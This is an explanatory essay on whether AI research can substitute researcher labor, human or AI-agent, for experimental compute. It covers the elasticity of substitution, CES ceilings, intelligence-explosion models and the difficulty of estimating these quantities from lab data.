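# Observable Signs That AI Research Is Substituting Labor for Compute

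## What would it mean for AI research to substitute labor for compute?

AI developers make progress with two main inputs, labor and computing power. Labor here means deciding what to try, writing code, designing tests and interpreting results. People do this work, and AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out long tasks largely on its own) now do a growing part of it. Developers need computing power for experiments, because theory alone seldom shows whether a change to a model's design or training data will help. As agents make labor abundant, the speed of AI progress comes to depend on how far extra labor can replace experiments that developers lack the computing power to run.

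### One decision, made two ways

Suppose a developer has to choose the text to train its next large language model on. Each candidate collection, with its rules for mixing sources, filtering and removing duplicates, is a data recipe. The direct method is to train a full-size model on every recipe and keep the best one, which takes little thought but an enormous amount of computing power. In practice, developers train small proxy models and trust that the recipes will rank the same way at full size.

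*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how far that trust is justified by training 1,050 models: 25 recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with three random starting points each. Comparing two recipes at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which would be better at 1 billion about 80 percent of the time, with around 2 percent of the compute. Larger test runs improved the predictions, as did a change in scoring that needed no extra chips. Scoring small models by the probability they assigned to correct answers, instead of counting correct answers, made several well-known benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable with 0.01 percent of the large model's compute. However, eight more elaborate methods, which extrapolated from several model sizes, did no better for their compute than ranking the recipes at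 one size.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a larger gain from a single idea: training the small proxy models at a much lower learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model). Researchers usually train all their proxy models with identical settings, for fairness. But each data recipe has its own best learning rate, and the team that trains the final model will tune it. Wang and colleagues showed that a slight change in the learning rate could reverse the ranking of two recipes. They explain that each training step's effect on the model's error has two parts. One is proportional to the learning rate and reflects how well the data suit the goal. The other is proportional to the square of the rate and can scramble the comparison, but it is negligible when the rate is tiny. With standard rates, the small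 models' ranking of 23 recipes had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking of tuned large models, where 1 would mean the same order. With much lower rates, the correlation rose above 0.92.

In this case, researchers used a lot of compute to discover how to save compute. The improved test takes a lab no more compute to run than the old one, but establishing that it works took more than 20,000 training runs.

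Some large runs remain necessary. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small runs alone cannot establish that small runs predict large ones, so somebody has to train larger models and check. Predictions can fail even over a small increase in model size. In one experiment in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating a limited set of Wikipedia-derived text 36 times gave better results than repeating it 24 times in a model with 35 million parameters, but worse results in one with 80 million.

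A developer with ten candidate recipes might test each one in a large run. Or it might do ten small runs, set them up more carefully, and confirm the result with one or two large runs. If both routes lead to an equally good choice, a developer that takes the second route has substituted labor for compute.

### The elasticity of substitution

Two definitions make this substitution measurable. Effective research labor is the research work that people do plus the human-equivalent work that AI agents do. Experimental compute is computing power used for research runs, as opposed to the final training of a released model or serving users. "Compute" alone is ambiguous. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) observes that writers on AI progress most often use it to mean training compute, and only sometimes experimental compute.

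The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how strongly the cost-minimizing ratio of two inputs responds to their relative price. Suppose research labor becomes half as expensive relative to compute. If σ is 0.5, a cost-minimizing lab will use about 40 percent more labor per unit of compute. That increase is too small to offset the lower price, so labor's share of the budget shrinks. If σ is 1, the lab doubles its ratio of labor to compute and the budget shares stay the same. If σ is 2, it quadruples the ratio and labor's share grows.

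It follows that a lab can use more labor per experiment than it did last year without σ being high. Some substitution happens at any σ above zero, and the size of the response to a given price change is what matters. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build their estimates on this relation. For a cost-minimizing firm with experimental compute K, labor L, wage w and compute price r,

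$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

so σ is the slope of a line through data on prices and input ratios. Their own attempt, with data on four labs, gave opposite answers depending on how they defined the compute input.

### The ceiling when compute is fixed

The standard formula for combining two inputs under a constant σ is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

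$$F = \left[\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here F is total research effort and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, and as L grows without limit with K fixed, the labor term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the compute term. Research effort levels off at γ^(1/ρ) × K, and adding more researchers, human or artificial, cannot raise it above that limit.

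Tom Davidson works out what this would mean for AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses F for the pace of AI software progress, sets today's pace at 1, and weights labor and compute equally. The last column below shows the resulting ceilings, and the other columns show the same formula's results for finite increases in labor.

| σ | Pace with 10× labor | Pace with 100× labor | Pace with 1,000× labor | Ceiling |
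|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |

The row for 0.71 matches an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval for labor and capital in American manufacturing. The research group Epoch AI had used that estimate to argue that compute would become a bottleneck early. Davidson thinks AI research lies somewhere between 0.83 and 1. The two rows differ by a factor of more than five in the distant future, but a tenfold increase in labor yields a pace of 2.4 in one and 2.8 in the other. Someone watching only the speed of progress would have great trouble telling these cases apart until labor had grown about a hundredfold.

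Judging by labs' budgets, equal weighting probably also makes the ceilings too high. If labs minimize costs, the weight on compute corresponds to its share of research spending at the starting point. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that this share is about two-thirds at frontier labs. A weight of two-thirds lowers the ceiling from about 6 to 2.8 at σ = 0.71, and from 32 to 7.6 at σ = 0.83.

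### Why σ matters for an intelligence explosion

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, while hardware stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then find further improvements. This loop increases only research labor, unless better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, therefore matters because it determines how much the extra labor helps when compute is fixed.

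Whitfill and Wu put the loop into an equation. With A for the quality of AI algorithms,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

where θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how the present quality of algorithms affects the search for new ones, and λ, at most 1, allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. Labor consists of human researchers plus AI copies, whose number rises in proportion to A. Whitfill and Wu then ask when A grows explosively with all hardware fixed, and the answer depends on σ.

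- If σ is below 1, research effort runs into its ceiling, and an explosion requires φ > 1. In words, algorithmic improvements would have to get easier to find as algorithms get better, so much so that a constant staff of humans would eventually have set off an explosion without any AI help. Whitfill and Wu call this "fairly implausible".
- If σ equals 1, the condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1. Extra AI researchers always add something, but the weight on compute discounts their contribution.
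- If σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1. Labor can carry research by itself in the long run, so an explosion needs only that the extra researchers outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

When σ = 1, there is no ceiling, but the discount can still be large enough to prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns to AI software research, defined so that a value above 1 means an explosion. Their central estimates were above 1 when they left out the compute constraint. Giving compute a weight of two-thirds reduces the returns to a third of their original value, which puts all the estimates below 1.

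Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* raises a serious objection to the σ < 1 case, which is that algorithmic improvements have historically also reduced the compute each experiment needs. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so the second input grows after all. Whitfill and Wu consider an alternative in which the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning runs that are a sizeable fraction of the largest training runs of the time. Efficiency gains do not raise that number, because they enlarge the frontier model and the experiment in the same proportion. The dispute therefore depends on whether research needs near-frontier experiments or can rely on small ones, which is the proxy-model problem at the level of the whole field.

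### Compute that buys labor

Before AI agents, a lab's wage bill was a fair measure of its labor, and its chips were a fair measure of everything else. These measures no longer work because agents do research labor on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates three uses of research compute in its model: final training runs, which produce the models a company releases; experimental compute; and research inference compute, which runs AI agents that do research work. In the CES formula, experimental compute is K, and research inference compute is a way of buying L.

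Compute per employee can mislead when some of the compute runs AI agents that do research labor. Suppose a lab with a constant staff has 1,000 units of compute for research, apart from final training, and uses 950 for experiments and 50 for agents. Two years later it has 2,000 units and uses 1,200 for experiments and 800 for agents. Compute for experiments has grown by about a quarter, while compute for agents has grown sixteenfold. The lab now uses far more labor relative to experiments, but an outsider might conclude that it is relying more on compute because compute per employee has doubled.

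Something like the second half of this example is under way at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not say what the share was, but it must have started at 1 percent or less to grow that much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than 600 dollars' worth of inference a day at the prices outside developers pay. Experiments per active experimenter were also at a record high. These figures show that OpenAI is using a great deal of artificial labor, but because its total compute had also grown considerably, they don't show whether that labor is replacing experiments or generating more of them.

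Public accounts are too coarse to isolate experimental compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training at 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. Over roughly the following year, they put it at 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The remainder includes experiments, but also the generation of synthetic training data and any compute that ran research agents. The agents' share was probably negligible in 2024 but may not be in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on research inference as a share of any lab's research spending.

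### Two accounts and five candidate signs

On the fixed-parameter account, σ is a constant of AI research, so forecasters can in principle estimate it from past data on prices and inputs and can extrapolate from that estimate. On the adaptive account, which Davidson takes from the economist Charles Jones, σ is low while research methods stay the same and rises once researchers rebuild their methods around abundant labor.

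Because the speed of progress separates high and low values of σ so late, researchers have looked to the way labs organize their work. There are five main candidates:

- Compute per researcher, meaning how much computing power a lab uses for each person, or each unit of effective labor, as their relative price changes.
- The split of research compute between agents and experiments.
- The scale of experiments, relative to the largest training runs of the same period.
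- Spending on research tools and on performance predictors, a term that covers any method of forecasting the result of a large run from small runs, partial runs or judgment.
- The adoption lag, which is the time from the first demonstration of an idea to its use in a frontier model.

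## How would a fixed and a changing elasticity look different in data?

Labs would show most of these signs to some degree whether the elasticity is fixed or changing. The two cases differ in how much labs should respond to a given price change and whether that response should keep growing afterward.

### The case for a constant σ

The argument for a constant elasticity starts from how little anyone knows about its value. Epoch's researchers write, in a passage Davidson quotes in the Forethought note, that they know of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed Oberfield and Raval's 2014 figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing.

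Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, later put the figure at 0.5 to 0.7. Using census records of individual plants, they compared places with high and low wages. Wages can be high because local technology makes workers more productive, which would spoil the comparison, so they looked for wage differences with other causes, such as a climate that attracts workers. For a single plant they found a σ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The sector as a whole is more flexible because customers move too: when wages rise, plants that rely on machinery can undercut plants that rely on people. In their simplest model the two effects combine as

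$$\sigma_{\text{sector}} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma_{\text{plant}} + \chi\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is the elasticity of demand (how strongly customers react to prices) and χ, between 0 and 1, measures how much plants differ in their mix of capital and labor. About a third of all substitution came from the movement of business between plants. An AI lab could do something similar by shifting money from compute-heavy projects to labor-heavy ones, without changing how it runs either kind.

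Wage gaps between places tend to last, so these plants had years to adapt, yet the estimated σ was still well below 1. Oberfield and Raval found that it declined slightly between 1972 and 2007, even as computers spread through factories. If σ for AI research were in the same range, the ceiling would be two to five times today's pace, with equal weights.

A constant elasticity is also easy to refute, which is a virtue in a theory. If σ is 0.7, slopes estimated on successive five-year periods must agree within error. Someone who believes that σ rises once researchers have adapted can explain a low estimate from any period by saying that they haven't adapted yet. No data could refute this view unless its proponents say beforehand how long adaptation should take.

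The weak point is applying estimates from factories to AI labs. Davidson notes that estimates of σ typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, while a software intelligence explosion would multiply labor by many powers of ten. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of having workers who are smarter or think faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company, and their median answer was six times. Davidson also finds it implausible that unlimited labor could speed up progress less than tenfold. If that is right, σ can't be below about 0.77, which rules out the whole manufacturing range. But this is a judgment informed by talks with researchers, and someone who doubts it can accept that the speedup has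 a low ceiling.

### The case for a σ that rises

In *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, Jones (2003) proposed that σ between capital and labor is low in the short run and 1 in the long run. He did so to reconcile most estimates of σ, which are below 1, with the history of American growth. Income per person had grown at a steady rate for 125 years while computers and other equipment kept getting cheaper, and standard growth theory can accommodate both facts only if σ is exactly 1.

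The reason is that a production technique is an idea that suits a particular mix of inputs. With y for output per worker and k for capital per worker, Jones writes

$$y = \left[\gamma\left(\frac{k}{k^*}\right)^{\rho} + 1-\gamma\right]^{1/\rho} y^*, \qquad \rho < 0$$

where k\* is the amount of capital per worker that the present technique suits, and y\* is the output it then yields. If k rises while k\* stays put, the extra capital soon stops helping, as it would with any σ below 1. But if someone finds a technique suited to the new mix, k\* catches up with k and the bracket returns to 1. Output then depends only on y\*, which Jones assumes to be Cobb-Douglas in k\*.

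Why should the long-run value be 1 and not, say, 0.8? Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, published in a journal the following year, derives it from the way people discover ideas. Each idea is a random draw of two numbers, a for how productive it makes labor and b for how productive it makes capital. Every technique is completely rigid, with output equal to the smaller of bK and aL. For each mix of inputs, a firm picks the best technique from all those that anyone has discovered. Jones then assumes that a and b follow independent Pareto distributions, which means that the chance of a new record beating the old one by at least 5 percent is the same however high the old record stands. After N attempts at research, expected output is proportional to

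$$\left(N K^{\beta} L^{\alpha}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where α and β describe how quickly good ideas for labor and for capital thin out. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so σ is 1 even though no single technique allows any substitution at all. Jones checked the result by simulation, this time giving each technique a σ of 0.5. Across 1,000 random draws of inputs and ideas, the exponent on capital came out at 0.325, against a prediction of one-third.

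The long-run value of exactly 1 is sensitive to Jones's assumptions. Jones's evidence for Pareto distributions comes from sources such as patent values and scientific publications, and Jones concedes that researchers often struggle to tell a Pareto distribution from a lognormal one. *A new class of production functions* shows that even slight changes to the assumptions overturn the Cobb-Douglas result. The manufacturing evidence is also hard to reconcile with a value of 1. Plants in high-wage and low-wage places can presumably choose from similar techniques, so on Jones's model their input ratios should respond one for one to wages, but Oberfield and Raval found less than half that response. When they allowed the whole technology frontier to shift in response to prices, however, they found that σ must lie between their baseline and 1. The evidence therefore supports the idea that flexibility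 increases with time better than it supports any particular long-run value.

Davidson applies Jones's hypothesis to AI research. If millions of AI researchers arrived tomorrow, progress would speed up only a little at first, because today's methods are designed for a world where thinking is scarce. The new workforce would then rebuild those methods. It could run smaller, far more carefully designed experiments, stop unpromising runs early and optimize all the software involved. In Davidson's extreme case, unlimited AIs work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so labor replaces the computer itself. Nobody would do this, but it shows that compute can't be strictly indispensable. Human organizations might need years or decades to reorganize like this, but with fast-thinking AIs, Davidson writes, "it could happen in days or weeks."

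That timing is the most doubtful part of the argument. New research methods have to be tested, and faster researchers don't make the chips that run the tests any faster. Establishing the learning-rate fix for proxy models took more than 20,000 training runs. A few weeks might be enough if the labor-heavy methods already exist and labs have ignored them only because researchers' time was too expensive. If someone still has to find those methods, the search will also need compute.

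σ could also move the other way. In an online exchange about the study of four labs, a reader worried that the elasticity might not have stayed constant while the industry grew so much, and that forecasters would have to extrapolate across the change from human to AI labor. Whitfill agreed, and added that σ might fall over time, in which case an explosion could start and then fizzle once σ dropped below 1. This could happen if labs make the easy substitutions first. After they have cut the wasteful runs and shrunk the ones that can be shrunk, the remaining experiments may be those that no amount of thinking can replace.

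### What a lab does when prices change

A lab that minimizes costs keeps moving money between compute and labor until the last dollar buys the same amount of research either way. With r for the price of compute and w for the wage, that means the ratio of the two inputs' marginal products must equal r/w. For the CES function this condition is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho-1} = \frac{r}{w}$$

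Since ρ − 1 equals −1/σ, taking logarithms and rearranging gives Whitfill and Wu's equation, in which ln(K/L) rises with ln(w/r) at a slope of σ, and shows that its constant is σ ln(γ/(1−γ)). To get spending instead of quantities, multiply K/L by r/w, which lowers the slope by one:

$$\ln\left(\frac{rK}{wL}\right) = (\sigma-1) \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

Now suppose labor becomes ten times dearer relative to compute, and a lab starts out spending two-thirds of its research budget on compute.

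| σ | Compute per unit of labor | Compute spending relative to labor spending | Compute share afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much | 39% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged | 67% |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 10 times as much | 95% |

Compute per unit of labor rises in every row, so an observer can tell whether σ is high or low only from the size of the rise or the direction in which spending moves.

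AI agents reverse the price change, because they make research labor cheaper relative to experiments. Here compute means experimental compute, and the cost of running agents counts as labor. A tenfold fall in the relative price of labor would raise the compute share from 67 percent to 86 percent if σ is 0.5, and lower it to 17 percent if σ is 2. So a growing compute share, which points to a high σ when compute is getting cheaper relative to labor, points to a low σ when agents are making labor cheaper relative to compute.

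When agents do the research work, its price relative to compute depends only on how much compute they need. If an agent needs c units of compute to do one unit of work, and compute costs r per unit, the work costs c × r, so its relative price is c. Cheaper chips don't change this ratio because they lower the cost of agents and experiments by the same proportion.

### A response that grows with time

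Under a constant σ, with no delays, a lab that faces a lasting price change moves to a new ratio of inputs and stays there. If methods adapt, the lab moves part of the way at once and the rest later. A simple pair of equations describes this, with p for the logarithm of w/r and m for the value of p that the lab's current methods suit:

$$\ln\left(\frac{K_t}{L_t}\right) = \text{constant} + \sigma_S\, p_t + (\sigma_L-\sigma_S)\, m_t$$

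$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \delta\,(p_{t-1}-m_{t-1})$$

Here σ_S is the short-run elasticity, σ_L is the long-run elasticity, and δ is the fraction of the remaining gap that researchers close each year by changing their methods. If the price ratio changes once and for all, the elasticity that an observer would measure n years later is

$$\sigma_n = \sigma_S + (\sigma_L-\sigma_S)\left[1-(1-\delta)^n\right]$$

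With illustrative values of 0.5 for the short-run σ, 1 for the long-run σ and 0.3 for δ, the same tenfold increase in the relative price of labor has the following effects.

| Years after the change | Measured σ | Compute per unit of labor | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.2 times as much | 39% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 4.5 times as much | 47% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 6.7 times as much | 57% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 9.7 times as much | 66% |

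The compute share falls from 67 to 39 percent and then recovers almost completely, even though prices don't change again. With a fixed σ of 0.5 it would stay at 39 percent, and with a fixed σ of 1 it would have stayed at 67 percent throughout. When agents make labor cheap, labor's share of spending should instead be the one that drops at first and then recovers. Data from a single lab would probably be less smooth than the table. In Jones's 2003 simulation, capital's share drifted down while the economy kept the same technique and jumped up whenever it switched to a better one.

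Davidson's adjustment period of "days or weeks" would make δ so large that even quarterly data would miss it. Observers would see only the long-run σ and take it for a constant. Davidson recognizes this, and the mistake would hardly matter for forecasting, since the two accounts would differ only about the first few weeks.

The adjustment is also hard to detect when prices follow a steady trend. If w/r rises by the same percentage every year, methods lag prices by a constant amount, and compute per unit of labor grows exactly as it would with a fixed elasticity equal to the long-run value, σ_L. A regression on such data recovers σ_L but not the short-run elasticity. Compute became cheaper relative to researchers for many years before agents arrived, so old data may contain little information about adaptation even if there was a lot of it. A sudden fall in the cost of research labor would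 be more informative, because prices would change faster than methods could adjust.

In principle, economists can separate slow movements in prices and inputs from quick ones. *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model* filters out the quick movements to estimate the long-run σ between capital and labor. Slow movements should give a clearly higher σ than quick ones on the adaptive account, and about the same σ on the fixed-parameter account. But the method needs longer records than AI labs have.

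Even a delayed response might not come from new methods, since hiring people takes months and building a data center takes years. Whitfill acknowledges that fast-growing labs may face such adjustment costs, as well as bulk discounts on chips, and that both may have changed over time. A lab with a constant σ of 1 that could not get its chips delivered would produce much the same path as the table above. Better evidence would come from a choice that a lab can change quickly, like moving chips it already owns from experiments to agents. If that split kept shifting long after the relative cost of agents had settled, changing methods would be the more likely cause.

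### The identification problem

So far only prices have moved. In other industries, spending shares have drifted a long way for reasons that economists still dispute. Capital's share of income in American leather manufacturing rose from 13 percent in 1960 to 46 percent in 1996, according to Jones's 2003 paper, while in motor vehicles it fell from 41 percent to 22 percent. One possible cause is biased technical change, meaning progress that makes one input more productive than the other. To include it, multiply each input in the CES function by its own productivity, A_K for compute and A_L for labor. The cost-minimization condition then gains a term:

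$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + (\sigma-1)\ln\left(\frac{A_K}{A_L}\right) + \text{constant}$$

A coding assistant that lets each researcher do more raises A_L. Training software that gets more results from the same chips raises A_K. The extra term disappears when σ is 1. When σ is below 1, a lab responds to more productive labor by using more compute per unit of labor, because compute has become the scarcer input.

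This term can make σ appear to change when it is constant. Suppose labor becomes ten times more expensive relative to compute in each of two periods, and compute per unit of labor grows 3.2-fold in the first period and 10-fold in the second. Someone who holds the adaptive account would conclude that σ had risen from 0.5 to 1. But a constant σ of 0.5 fits equally well if labor's productivity grew tenfold relative to compute's during the second period, since the new term then contributes a further factor of 3.2. The difference matters a lot because a σ of 0.5 implies a ceiling that more productive labor cannot raise. If compute's productivity had instead grown tenfold relative to labor's, the ratio of compute to labor would not have changed during the second period, and σ would have appeared to be zero.

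Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that this is a general problem. They concluded that the same data could have come from a production function "having an arbitrary elasticity or bias at the observed points" (quoted in Stewart and Li, *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*). Each year's figures show which mix of inputs firms used and the rate at which they would have traded one input for the other. σ describes how that rate changes along a curve of equally productive mixes. But by the next year technology has moved the curve, and even with better records of prices and inputs, we could not tell how much of the change in the figures was movement along it.

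The result holds only if economists assume nothing about how technology changes, and their estimates depend heavily on what they assume. Oberfield and Raval report that a 1976 study of the United States found a σ of 1 by assuming that progress favored neither input, and that later studies which allowed for a bias found values from 0.5 to 0.9. Jones also notes in a footnote that time-series estimates near 1 typically ignore technical change, which pushes them toward 1. Some of the evidence for a high σ may therefore reflect this omission, which weakens one argument for the adaptive account.

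Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, answered the pessimists with simulations. They generated artificial data with a known σ and bias, then checked which statistical methods recovered them. Estimating the production function together with the cost-minimization conditions worked better than estimating any single equation, especially when they normalized the function by measuring every variable relative to a baseline point. Stewart and Li cite the paper as support for the method, while Oberfield and Raval cite it as proof that recovering the true σ is hard even with assumptions about the bias.

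Stewart and Li then tried the approach on Canadian data for 1961 to 2012, which a single agency had compiled to a consistent standard. They let each input's productivity grow at its own rate, which could speed up or slow down. The estimation found several competing solutions, and the data could not be used to estimate σ separately from the biases. Whitfill and Wu's regression uses a decade of partly guessed figures from four AI labs, which is unlikely to be enough if half a century of a country's official accounts is not.

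Oberfield and Raval found that the bias in American manufacturing accelerated after 2000, and AI agents are a strong reason to expect a similar break in AI research. A steady bias would therefore be a risky assumption, though it would make the problem easier. Oberfield and Raval avoid it by using wage differences unrelated to technology. An equivalent for AI labs would be a chip shortage or an export restriction that hit some labs harder than others for reasons unrelated to their research methods.

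Knowing why a lab adopted a method can also help distinguish substitution from compute-saving technical change. Training proxy models at a lower learning rate is technical change, because it requires hardly any extra labor and a lab would do it whatever researchers cost. Having a team of agents spend a week criticizing the design of every large run makes sense only when their work is cheap, so a lab that starts doing this because agents have become cheaper is substituting labor for compute. Both practices reduce the number of large runs and would look alike in the lab's accounts.

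### Models without a constant elasticity

The CES function holds σ constant for convenience, but σ may vary with the mix of inputs. *A new class of production functions* derives a broader family from Jones's idea of random techniques, with Cobb-Douglas and CES as special cases. Oberfield and Raval assume no formula for the manufacturing sector as a whole and define its σ as the response to a small price change, given the plants that exist at the time. *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change* (Feder, 2026) keeps the CES formula but splits technology's effect on the output of 32 OECD countries into three parts: a general gain in productivity, a bias toward one input, and an effect that works through substitution.

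If σ depends on the mix of inputs, it can change without any adaptation. It might be high while labor is scarce and fall as labor becomes abundant, which would produce the fizzle that Whitfill describes. Distinguishing this kind of change from one caused by new methods would require prices to move back. If agent labor became expensive again, a σ that depends only on the mix would return to its old value, but a lab that had learned to manage with smaller experiments would keep that ability.

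Davidson questions the CES formula itself. With σ below 1, the formula assumes that the scarcer input limits the pace of research. But AI developers may have several separate routes to better systems, such as extrapolating from small experiments, building better software around existing models, or having models generate their own training data. Each route would have its own σ, and labs would put their resources into whichever one worked best with abundant labor. An estimate averaged over labs' past work could therefore be accurate for that work and still understate what labs can do once labor is abundant.

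## What does compute per researcher show?

Whitfill and Wu used compute per researcher to make the first empirical estimate of σ for AI research. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' time, so, assuming labs minimize costs, they could estimate σ from how much compute per researcher grew.

In an online debate about Davidson's Forethought note, a critic estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in thirteen years and research labor by three or four, which implies that compute per researcher rose by four or five. The critic thought this ruled out a very low σ. With a very low σ, the critic argued, labs would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, and they had not. Another participant replied that relative prices had also changed by many orders of magnitude, so compute per researcher would have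 risen unless σ was close to zero.

### Four labs from 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures for DeepMind (2014 to 2024), OpenAI (2016 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and the Chinese lab DeepSeek (2023 and 2024). Their main regressions use 27 firm-years, two more than the 25 in those ranges.

| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Includes sales, operations and product staff |
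| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job postings, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Much of the second group is guesswork |
| Price of compute | Epoch's data on chip rental prices, matched to each lab's cloud provider | Guesswork about which chips a lab was using |
| Training compute | Epoch's database of notable models, added up by year | In a year with no major release, the previous year's figure stands |
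| Research compute | One-third of training compute | Rests on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 |

Errors that stay constant over time don't affect the estimate of σ, which depends only on how the variables move together. If researchers were always half of a lab's staff, for example, counting all employees would give the same estimate. But OpenAI went from a nonprofit research organization to a large consumer business over the period, so researchers have probably become a smaller share of its staff. If so, compute per researcher grew faster than compute per employee, and the estimate of σ is too low.

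The estimate of research compute is far too low. A reader of an early version calculated that the method gives OpenAI about $30 million of research compute for 2023 and 2024, but the company is known to have spent around $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. The reply was that a proportional error makes no difference as long as it is unrelated to prices. That is correct, but nobody knows whether an error this large stayed proportionally the same for eleven years.

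Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58 when the input is raw compute, which would make labor and compute close substitutes. Taken literally, a tenfold rise in the price of labor relative to compute would lead labs to use about 380 times as much compute per employee. When they measure compute in near-frontier experiments instead, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

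| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

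The standard errors in parentheses are probably too small, because they are based on only four companies and don't account for the guesswork in the data. When Whitfill and Wu simulated that guesswork, the standard errors of the two main estimates rose to 0.66 and 0.42. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first σ then runs from 1.3 to 3.9, and the interval for the second extends up to 0.7, the manufacturing figure that Epoch borrowed.

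Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively the same in every check, but in the raw-compute column, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold of 1. The estimate for 2020 onward has such a wide margin of error that it is compatible with almost any σ of interest. One reader noticed that compute per employee in their charts had not risen much since 2018, so most of the evidence for a high σ comes from the years when these labs were small.

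Something that made researchers more productive could raise their wages and also let each of them use more compute, which would look like substitution. To check for this, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the price variation that follows skilled wages in the place where each lab is based. The results, shown in the last row, changed little.

Better algorithms cause a further problem for the raw-compute estimate. If each unit of compute does more research than it did a year ago, useful compute has become cheaper faster than chip rental prices suggest. In online discussion Whitfill accepted that their equation left this out. It is the biased technical change of the identification problem, and its size is easy to work out. Suppose that compute's productivity rises by s percent for every 1 percent rise in the relative price of labor. The slope in the data is then σ + (σ − 1)s, so a slope of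 2.58 implies

$$\sigma = \frac{2.58 + s}{1 + s}$$

This gives 1.79 if s is 1 and 1.40 if s is 3. The correction brings σ closer to 1 but never below it.

### Counting experiments instead of chips

The second model starts from the idea that an experiment has to keep pace with the models it is meant to improve. With K for research compute and T for training compute, Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments as

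$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

K/T is the number of full-size training runs that the research compute could support. The factor x, which is at least 1, is how much researchers gain by extrapolating from smaller runs. If they can learn as much from an experiment at one-thousandth of full size, x is 1,000 and the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Magnusson and colleagues' comparisons of data recipes used about 2 percent of the larger model's compute, which would correspond to an x of about 50 if being right 80 percent of the time is good enough.

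One near-frontier experiment costs rT/x. Putting this price into the cost-minimization condition, with H for human staff, gives

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + (1-\sigma)\ln T - (1-\sigma)\ln x + \text{constant}$$

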